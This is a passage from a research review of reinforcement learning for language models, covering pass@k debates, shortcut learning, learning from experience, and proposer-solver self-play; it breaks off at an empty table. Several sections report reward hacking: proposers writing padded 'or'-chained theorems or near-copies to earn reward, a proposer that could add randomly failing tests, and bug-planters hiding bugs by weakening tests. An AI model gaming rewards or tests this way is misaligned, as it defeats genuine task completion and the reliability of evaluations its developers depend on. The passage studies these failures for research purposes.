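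Training first on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related. Training first on puzzles about matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help. In a harder family of puzzles, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero, even with partial credit.

This result is hard to explain if training only made an uncommon answer dependable, but it does not show that the model could now handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, with 60 to 70 percent success, but it still scored near zero when the task needed a different kind of solution.

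### Building shortcuts from simple rules

A pretrained model's training data is too large to search for every relevant example, so nobody can be sure that a skill was absent from it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters. Its rules let the model replace a letter with a particular string, or contract the string back into the letter. The pretraining data contained only single applications of these rules, one after another. In post-training, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens.

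The harder problems needed more single steps than that limit allowed. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After GRPO training on problems from the three easier levels, it could solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 tries.

The reward checked only the format, whether each line followed on from the one before, and whether the last letter was right. A false rewrite that happened to lead to the right letter would have earned full reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore audited every rewrite by comparing it with the known rules. Suppose one rule contracts "ae" to "c", another contracts "bc" to "a", and a third contracts "dff" to "b". The audit sorted rewrites into four types:

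| Type of rewrite | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | "ae" to "c" | It is one of the rules |
| Sequential shortcut | "bae" to "a" | It does two contractions in a row |
| Parallel shortcut | "dffae" to "bc" | It does two separate contractions at once |
| False | "dff" to "c" | No combination of rules gives it |

At first the model mostly got better at using single rules. Sequential shortcuts then overtook single rules after about 12,500 training iterations, while parallel shortcuts grew more slowly. By the end, most of the sequential shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier in training. It had accumulated valid methods that never appeared in its pretraining data.

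Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by copying its successful attempts and discarding the failures. This model improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were false. Copying a successful attempt also copies any false step in it that did no harm. GRPO learns from the failures as well. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a false rewrite appears in one of the successes and five of the failures. Copying the successes makes that rewrite more likely. Under GRPO, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the attempts containing the rewrite total 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and the rewrite becomes less likely. In general, GRPO makes a step more likely if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures on the same problem.

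The shortcuts developed readily only if the pretraining data contained runs of several contractions in a row. A control model that saw a similar share of contractions, but in shorter runs, developed few shortcuts. This fits the coverage results, since the base model could produce the pieces of the solutions but not the complete solutions.

The hard problems were hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment shows that reward training can create new methods, but not that it can solve problems the old methods could never solve.

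The same thing happened in Qwen3-4B, a full language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using made-up symbols for the gates, and then set a limit too short for that method. Before reward training, it rarely solved the longer circuits even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, and every step in those solutions was valid. It also used one shortcut that training had never required, in seven of the nine circuits where it would have helped. A shortcut with a different structure would have helped in 11 circuits, but the model never used it correctly.

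### Which findings conflict

Many of these results differ because the researchers tested different problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2 percent of one standard set of 500 mathematics problems within 256 tries, so Yue and colleagues could have seen new abilities on only 19 of them. Sun and colleagues, and Abdulsalam and colleagues, looked for problems that the starting model could not solve. Reward training could sharpen existing abilities on problems the starting model can already solve and also add new methods for problems it cannot.

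The Manufactoria result conflicts with Yue and colleagues' broader conclusion that the base model limits what current reward training can achieve. That conclusion fits most of the models they tested, but it does not hold in general, since the same basic algorithm took a model in Manufactoria from no successes in 128 tries to nearly complete success. Yue and colleagues did suggest that better exploration might get past the limit.

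The evidence also conflicts on whether ordinary reward training reduces what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues mostly found that it does, but Bansal and colleagues' results for base models point the other way. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary training on five models as a baseline for their own method. Pass@256 changed by −18 to +24 percentage points, depending on the model and the test, with an average change of −0.5 points.

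Pass@k can also miss something useful that training has added. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with its reward-trained version on 120 AIME problems. At k = 256 the two scored almost the same, 61.6 and 61.4 percent, which looks like pure sharpening. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text, except at the about 4 percent of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens. At those positions the hybrid used the trained model's choice.

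The hybrid gained 90 percent of the improvement in pass@1 and reached 67.5 percent at k = 256, well above the trained model's score. The trained model's choices were evidently better than one would judge from its own score at k = 256. Its weakness may have been a lack of variety. A set of 16 answers from the trained model typically had about three different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model and 10 for the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that variety was the cause. The hybrid's lead over the base model was within the margin of error, and the hybrid had to run both models at every step.

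They also tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that favours whole answers that already have a high probability under the base model. It improved pass@1 by 2 to 4 percentage points on an easier set of problems, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Simply making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, produced 35 percent of the gain from training. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points made it worse, although the trained model used the word often. The benefit seems to depend on making the right choice at the right point, and pass@k does not show whether the base model could have made the same choices by itself.

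### A few solutions from a teacher

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, another option is to show it a few solutions. Cai and colleagues first had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose 20 to 43 problems near that boundary, had a teacher model write worked solutions, and trained the original model to imitate them. They then ran ordinary GRPO on a wider set of problems. They ran this cycle three times, measuring the boundary again each time.

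Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points across the five models. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had not solved in 256 tries, but failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved. By contrast, ProRL's second model lost the ability to solve more than three problems for each new one it could solve.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. For one of the five models, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but Cai and colleagues count 86. The starting scores are also oddly low. One model had already learned from a strong DeepSeek reasoning model, yet its first-try score on AIME 2024 was zero. A length limit may have cut off its answers, in which case some of the later gain could come from learning to finish sooner. Cai and colleagues don't report that limit, name the teacher, or test how much the worked solutions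 would help without the reinforcement learning that followed.

This method combines a little distillation with a lot of exploration. The model generates most of the attempts itself, but the step that makes the hardest problems learnable comes from outside the model. Each model received between 60 and 103 worked solutions over all three rounds, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek-AI used for distillation. People could write that many, though not for unsolved problems.

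The other experiments needed less help, and none gave the model solutions to the hard problems. Sun and colleagues supplied test cases that could give partial credit, or related puzzles to practise on first. Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed in easier problems of the same kind. These experiments come closer to self-generated exploration because the model found every solution itself, but people still decided what counted as partial success and which easier problems would lead to the harder ones. The contrast between Sun and colleagues' two sets of practice puzzles shows how much the choice of easier problems matters, and a model that trains without people would have to make that choice itself.

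## Whether to start from human text or from experience alone

Almost every model in the experiments so far learned from human text before it began to explore. Some researchers think that starting this way holds AI back and that a system should learn mainly or even entirely from the results of its own actions. The best-known statement of their case is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, from April 2025. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

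Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has made AI very general. But they argue that imitation alone probably can't make it superhuman in many important fields, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data won't help for long either, since a learner that keeps improving will outgrow it. Experience, meaning data from the agent's own interaction with its surroundings, gets richer as the agent improves.

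### What learning from experience would involve

The agent that Silver and Sutton describe learns from one continuous stream of events that can last for years, whereas a language model usually carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. A health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise through their wearable devices for months, and recommend things whose benefits only come later. Besides writing text, the agent could run code, operate a telescope or control a robot arm in a laboratory, and learn from the results.

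Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measured consequences. At present, an expert often judges a model's answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it, so the model gets no credit for a good strategy that the expert doesn't recognize. Under their proposal, a cake recipe would be rewarded according to whether people liked the cake. If a user asked to get fitter, a separate network would turn that request into a combination of measurements such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction.

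The agent would also not have to reason in human terms. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find better ones. The agent could plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of its actions.

Silver and Sutton support this last point with a thought experiment. An agent trained to copy human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits in objects, one trained 1,000 years ago by appeal to God, one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against reality in this way will only repeat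 what people already believe.

The thought experiment is a good argument for testing ideas against the world, but a weak one for starting without human knowledge. Newton had studied the physics of his day before he replaced it. Most of what Silver and Sutton propose would also work with a pretrained model, and the fitness example seems to need one, because the system has to understand the request. Their main example of success, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

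### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for leaving out human data altogether comes from Go. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts that AlphaGo first studied games between people, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., *Nature*, 2017) describes the method. Before each move, the program used its network to search possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.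 After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

That score overstates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent, since it had the same kind of network and the same training algorithm but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The match shows that a program trained without human games can become stronger than one that used them. But Master also used some hand-designed features, so the match doesn't show whether the human games made it weaker.

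Go suited this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a computer can work out the position after any move, look ahead without error and play millions of games. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to judge the result. When a program plays itself, its opponent improves as it does, and one side wins every game, even if both play at random. AlphaGo Zero therefore had successes to learn from in its first game, and it never faced the groups of all-failed attempts that stop GRPO from learning.

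In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton adds that mathematics shares part of this advantage, because a proof checker gives the exact effect of each step. In most of the world, an agent would have to learn what its actions do, and Sutton says that no AI system has yet learned such a model and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample, since in 2019 it mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned, though it practised in games with exact rules and clear scores. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered itself.

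Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these methods did not carry over from games to open-ended problems, which have many goals and few precise rewards. They say that researchers turned to human text because it covered many kinds of task, but that the resulting systems lacked the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover knowledge for themselves.

### Whether imitation traps a model

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that starting from human text does a model lasting damage. They think predicting this text leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that no small change improves although a much better one exists further away. Most text gives results without the reasoning behind them. A model that reads "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer or pick up a surface pattern without learning to multiply. Reinforcement learning then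 explores methods close to these and may never find a more general one.

The main experiment used Go on a small 9×9 board. One program learned from scratch using only rewards. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its imitation of them. The first program beat the second in 66 percent of games when the penalty was weak and in 92 percent when it was five times stronger. It won every game against a program that had only imitated the players.

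This is better evidence against the penalty than against the human start. The penalty changes the goal of training from winning to a compromise between winning and playing like the human experts. That goal doesn't depend on where training begins, so a program starting from random moves would have had the same handicap under the same penalty. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could play equally well. They reply that language models need the penalty because without it the models start producing gibberish that still earns reward. This is a serious problem when the reward comes from a model that can score gibberish highly, but less so when it comes from a proof checker. ProRL also worked with a looser version of the penalty.

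Han and colleagues ran a smaller test on language models. They gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of vectors and asked it to pick out those at right angles to a given vector.

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the pretrained model | 88% | 89% |
| Rewards only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitating answers, then rewards | 100% | 80% |

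The example answers contained no working, so the model that imitated them learned to answer immediately and had no written reasoning for the rewards to strengthen. This fits the loss of coverage that Bansal and colleagues saw when reinforcement learning followed imitation. However, all three models in the table had been pretrained on human text, and the one then trained only on rewards did best, so the harm came from imitating a narrow set of bare answers.

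Han and colleagues also tested whether models from 2024 could write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, given the full rules. In a language with only eight commands, OpenAI's o1 averaged about 59 percent across the tests, while the other five models averaged 3 percent. They attribute the gap to o1's extra reinforcement learning. But o1 was also pretrained on human text, and in the second language it did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which lacked the extra reinforcement learning. Results from such old models are also weak evidence of how well current ones transfer what they know.

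### Where the first successes would come from

A learner without human text faces the search problem that pretraining solves. Han and colleagues themselves call reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in natural language, which has a vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens. The problem doesn't arise in Go because every game has a winner, but a hundred random attempts at a proof would normally all fail.

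Learning from experience alone may not be enough even with an exact simulator and a clear winner. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from human games as well as its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on Ye and colleagues' real robot arm, which also suggests that experience alone may not be enough.

Han and colleagues propose getting the first successes from artificial tasks instead. A model would start with logic games that use only a few symbols, where random attempts sometimes work, and move to larger vocabularies as it improved. Researchers would then keep the network's middle layers, which they hope would contain general reasoning skills, and retrain the input and output layers for language.

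Han and colleagues leave open which games to use and how to make the skills transfer. As evidence of transfer, they say that developers often train models on computer code before ordinary language, apparently with some benefit to reasoning. But people wrote that code, and the models learned by imitating it, so this only shows that skills can transfer from a more formal language. Han and colleagues also admit that badly chosen games could confine a model just as human text might. People would still be guiding the search in the sense that someone has to choose the games.

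### The end point or only the path

With a realistic amount of training, a bad starting point can limit what a model finds. This happened to Clay and colleagues' model that had learned to avoid the right answer, and to Abdulsalam and colleagues' model that had seen only short runs of contractions. But the remedy was a better starting point, and neither experiment is evidence that the model would have done well with no pretraining.

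To test whether human data limits final performance, researchers could train two copies of the same network with the same rewards and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. One would first learn from human data, and the other would start from random parameters. Both would need to practise until they stopped improving, since the copy that started from scratch might trail for a long time before overtaking the other. If the copy that started with human data stopped improving at a lower level in repeated runs, the human data would be limiting its final performance. If both reached the same level, the human data would have saved a great deal of practice without changing the final result.

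Researchers can run this test in board games but not in language, where the copy with random parameters would never get its first reward. They could instead vary how much human text the model trains on first, by taking runs like Bansal and colleagues', which began at early stages of pretraining, and continuing them until performance levels off. If the models trained on less text ended up ahead, that would be evidence for the trap Han and colleagues describe.

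### The companies betting on experience

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026), the company's seed round in April raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation and was the largest ever in Europe. Three of the cofounders who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

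Silver now argues for less use of human data than the 2025 essay did. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and predicts that attempts to build superintelligence from language models will fail. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, summarises the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to discover everything from basic movement to new science by acting "in a world built to teach it".

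Sutton and Javed, who announced their own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026, have a different objection, which is that a model's parameters normally stop changing once people start using it. They argue that the world is far too complex for any model to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep correcting itself wherever it is. They accept pretraining. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like.

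For the same reason, they are wary of worlds that people build for training. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To make suitable synthetic data, experts would first have to work out how such a drone should fly. When the interviewer objects that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulation, Javed replies that engineers fix the simulators whenever they don't match real roads. Javed would rather the agent learned its own simulator and fixed it from experience. On this point, Oak Lab disagrees with Ineffable at least as much as with the companies that build language models.

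A well-known problem in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what a network has already learned. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most parameters barely change. A second method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random settings, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety a network starts with. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing model, and would instead train a new foundation model with them from the start, which could still include training on human text.

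According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post compares one of these methods with standard training on a data stream that mixes real patterns with noise. The new method learned the patterns, while standard training absorbed much of the noise. This would help any agent that learns from raw experience, but it is a long way from the company's goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says that with current technology, just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

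## Models that set their own problems

AlphaGo Zero always had a suitable opponent because it played against itself. A language model trained on mathematics or programming has no such opponent, so researchers have tried to provide one by having a proposer set problems for a solver. The same model can play both roles. If the proposer keeps finding problems that are just hard enough, the solver always has something to learn, and people don't have to write the problems.

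Proposer-solver self-play has weaker incentives than self-play in Go. In Go, the two players have opposite goals, so a program earns reward only by playing well. A proposer usually earns reward for problems that the solver finds difficult but not impossible, even if they teach the solver nothing useful.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues published Absolute Zero, a well-known version for language models, in May 2025. Every task comes from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver has to work out whichever one is missing.

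| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | The answer matches the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | Input | The program turns this input into the given output |
| Induction | Examples of inputs and outputs, with a short description | Program | The program also works on hidden examples |

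To create a deduction or abduction task, the proposer looks at a few past tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. A code executor then runs the program and rejects it if it crashes or uses certain risky packages. It runs each program twice to catch any that behave randomly. The run also produces the correct output, so the proposer doesn't have to supply it. For an induction task, the proposer writes new inputs and a description for an existing program.

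The solver then attempts the tasks, the executor checks its answers, and training updates the model on both roles. The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

The proposer earns a learnability reward, which depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

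The proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and 0.5 if it succeeds in four. But if the solver's chance of success on each attempt is 1/8, all eight attempts fail about 34 percent of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. For a chance of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about 26 percent of the time.

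Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 percentage points and that of the coding version by 15.2, although every training task was about code. Similar models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The coding version averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on human-written problems. But three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better in mathematics alone, and the best of them scored 45.8, against 39.1 for Absolute Zero.

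These tests allowed one answer per problem, so they can't separate new abilities from sharpening. The general model's combined average after self-play was 46.8, compared with 46.7 for its ordinary instruction-following version.

Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter one and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. A weaker Llama model produced some worrying reasoning during training and gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it was trained instead on human-written mathematics problems.

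### Planting and repairing bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in existing software projects and to repair them. They started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. They argue for self-play in real code by imagining a person who practises only with a Python interpreter, and who could learn every detail of the language but little about how people build large programs.

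To plant a bug, the model explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It then submits the files needed to run the tests and read the results, a change that breaks the code, and a second change that removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests passed before the bug, that enough of them fail afterwards, and that the second change hides some of these failures. The checks also undo the change to each file separately to confirm that every changed file contributes to the bug.

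To repair a bug, the model gets the broken project and the missing tests, which show what the code should do, but no written description. The system deletes the project's version history so the model can't look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before grading, so editing them doesn't help. The system reuses some failed repairs as new bugs to fix. These resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than a block of deleted code does.

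The reward for a repair is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug is −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks, −0.8 if the repair attempts all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero's proposer | Self-play SWE-RL's bug planter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
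| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

For valid bugs, the second reward is the first multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so both favour the same level of difficulty.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The issues in both benchmarks are described in ordinary language, unlike the self-play tasks. Wei and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same projects using human-written issues and tests. The self-play model scored higher than this version on both benchmarks throughout training.

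That comparison is stronger evidence for self-generated problems than Absolute Zero's scores, because both models started from the same point and practised on the same software. But people had written that software and told the model what kinds of bugs to plant. When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the training worked least well. Training worked best when the model was told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes recorded in the version history.

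### How much the proposer's reward matters

In both experiments, rewarding the proposer for difficulty added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the combined average fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 when they stopped showing the proposer past tasks, and by 3.5 when they limited it to deduction tasks. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference when they rewarded every valid bug equally. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the model too little information about what made a bug hard.

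*CompassPlay* (September 2026) includes another test in Absolute Zero's setting. Training only the solver gave an average coding accuracy of 55.0 percent. Also rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised this to 56.9 percent but left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged at about 48 percent. The solver-only figures come from a single run.

These results do not show that a proposer can stay the same throughout training, because both roles shared one set of parameters in all three experiments, so training the solver changed the proposer too. Wei and colleagues found that practising repairs on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to generate new ones.

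In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used separate models as proposer and solver, which let them freeze the proposer completely. The solver quickly mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen proposer could write, leaving fewer useful problems to practise on. Freezing the proposer still worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but not as well as training it.

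### How the loop stalls

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play on a fixed set of hard problems for longer than most earlier experiments, to see how far it could go. The problems were theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The team sampled 5,000 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, and kept 3,323 after removing those that GPT-5 mini classified as impossible because of errors in translating them into Lean.

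The solver and the proposer both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every problem. For each problem the solver had not yet solved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for it to practice on.

When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it eventually learned to write needlessly complex theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". Fewer than 10 percent of the original problems had such conclusions, but the share among the proposer's problems rose above 80 percent, and their average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver had more usable practice problems than before, but the extra practice did not help it solve more of the original ones.

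Wei and colleagues explain why a capable proposer would collapse in this way. It needs only one feature it can adjust to control the difficulty. In multiplication, for example, it can make the numbers longer each time the solver improves. It can also chain several problems together and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that gets each problem right 75 percent of the time completes a chain of five only 24 percent of the time. Once the solver improves to 90 percent per problem, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to 25 percent. The proposer keeps earning nearly the highest possible reward, but the solver practises only one narrow skill.

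A proposer that can write the tests could earn even more reward by adding one that fails at random, because nothing the solver learns would then change the result. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against pushing this kind of self-play to its limit, even though one would do so in Go. They recommend basing the problems on large amounts of varied real-world material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

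### Adding a Guide

Bailey and colleagues' remedy was a third role, the Guide. This is another copy of the starting model, which scores each practice theorem for relevance to the unsolved problem (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and unnecessary assumptions (0 or 1):

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions)

The score is never negative, and it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so a theorem has to be both relevant and suitably hard. With the Guide, the proposer's conclusions stayed about as short and simple as those of the original problems.

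A curve fitted to the results projected that the full method would eventually solve 7 percent more of the problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this gain did not depend on the Guide, since the projected limit was 67.1 percent of the problems with it and 65.5 percent without it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this one is 1.6 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved problems mattered more than the Guide. With neither, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

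The full method also solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to solve in 4 million attempts. But it had 8 million attempts, and a second run of ordinary training might also have solved a few of them.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had made nearly 1,900 attempts per problem, including attempts at its practice theorems, and had trained on the problems themselves. The result is good evidence that long practice can make up for a model's much smaller size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model is better at proving theorems in general.

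People also contributed to the Guide's judgement. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules during a long trial run, checking the proposer's theorems for flaws and telling the Guide to penalize them. They did not train the Guide during self-play, but they expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns which practice is useful. A proposer might also learn to exploit a fixed Guide, as models sometimes exploit other rewards.

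### When the solver stops varying its answers

The solver can also cause self-play to stall. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and reinforcement learning often reduces it. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method closely related to GRPO, its entropy fell so quickly that its eight attempts at a theorem were nearly identical and usually all succeeded or all failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had little to learn from. Self-play with CISPO had essentially the same projected limit as CISPO without self-play.

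Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler rule. They trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. The solver's entropy remained stable, and the proposer kept learning. They think CISPO could also work if training rewarded variety or penalized the solver for moving too far from its starting model.

### Choosing practice for a particular goal

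DeepMind's AlphaProof can practise for a single hard problem. A version of Google's Gemini model writes variants of that problem, and AlphaProof trains on them as it works towards a proof. Bailey and colleagues note that the Gemini model does not learn as this happens. That limits how long the practice stays useful, though this may matter less when the goal is to solve one problem.

The solver's success rate doesn't measure whether a problem helps with a particular goal. The solver might succeed 25 percent of the time on each of two problems, even though only one exercises the skill it needs. The most direct test is to train a copy of the solver on some proposed problems and see whether it improves. An earlier method called SOAR does this, but it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR required 16 separate training runs at every step.

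CompassPlay uses an estimate that takes less computation. It calculates which small change to the solver's parameters would most increase the probability of a correct solution, both for a proposed task and for reference tasks that represent the goal. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

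CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics in Absolute Zero's coding setting, with 32 solved mathematics problems as the reference. The mathematics gain was about as large as the variation in scores between runs. CompassPlay also needed more computing, and with equal computing time its lead shrank to about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The 32 problems gave it some human help that Absolute Zero did not have.

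A second experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean problems. The proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, with that theorem's proof as the reference. The proposer could match the reference most easily by restating the same theorem with different names, and by the 75th round, 96 percent of eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls as a proposal shares more of its tokens with the original theorem, kept copying below 0.5 percent from the 60th round on.

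With this correction, CompassPlay took 93 rounds to solve as many problems as training with the difficulty reward solved in 150, and it used 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 it had solved 2,031, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once.

*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer for the solver's measured progress. It tests the solver on a fixed set of questions after each batch of problems, then calculates the reward for each problem by multiplying the change in accuracy by the solver's success rate on that problem. This method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by 4.9 points. Because every problem in a batch shares the same change in accuracy, the reward doesn't show which problems caused the improvement. Li and colleagues call their method data-free, but they first trained the proposer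 on 4,000 examples from an existing dataset, and the fixed test questions also come from an outside source.

### Tasks with no ready-made answer

A proposer can easily write a mathematics question in ordinary language, but usually no program can supply the right answer. R-Zero, a 2025 method with a proposer and a solver, has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. CPMöbius does the same. This removes the need for an answer key, but if the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training reinforces it.

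*Explorer-Zero*, from October 2026, avoids voting by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it. One of its environments is AppWorld, a collection of simulated applications that an agent controls through code. The proposer explores the environment, chooses a task and completes it. The system saves the final state, and the proposer writes a description that fits what it did. The solver starts from the same initial state, is given only the description, and succeeds if it reaches a matching final state.

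Every accepted task is therefore possible, and no model has to judge the result. The proposer can also set tasks that the solver often fails, because describing a task one has just done may be easier than doing it on request.

The proposer marks intermediate steps as it works, and the system saves the state after each one. A solver that fails to finish the task earns partial credit for the steps it completed. Here the model creates this kind of help, which Sun and colleagues had to supply themselves in the Manufactoria experiment. By the end of training in AppWorld, 22 percent of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39 percent without partial credit.

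The proposer earns the highest main reward when the solver succeeds half the time, and it gets small bonuses for marking more steps and using a wider range of actions. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed by a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two environments and by a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld (science tasks) | AppWorld |
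|---|---|---|---|
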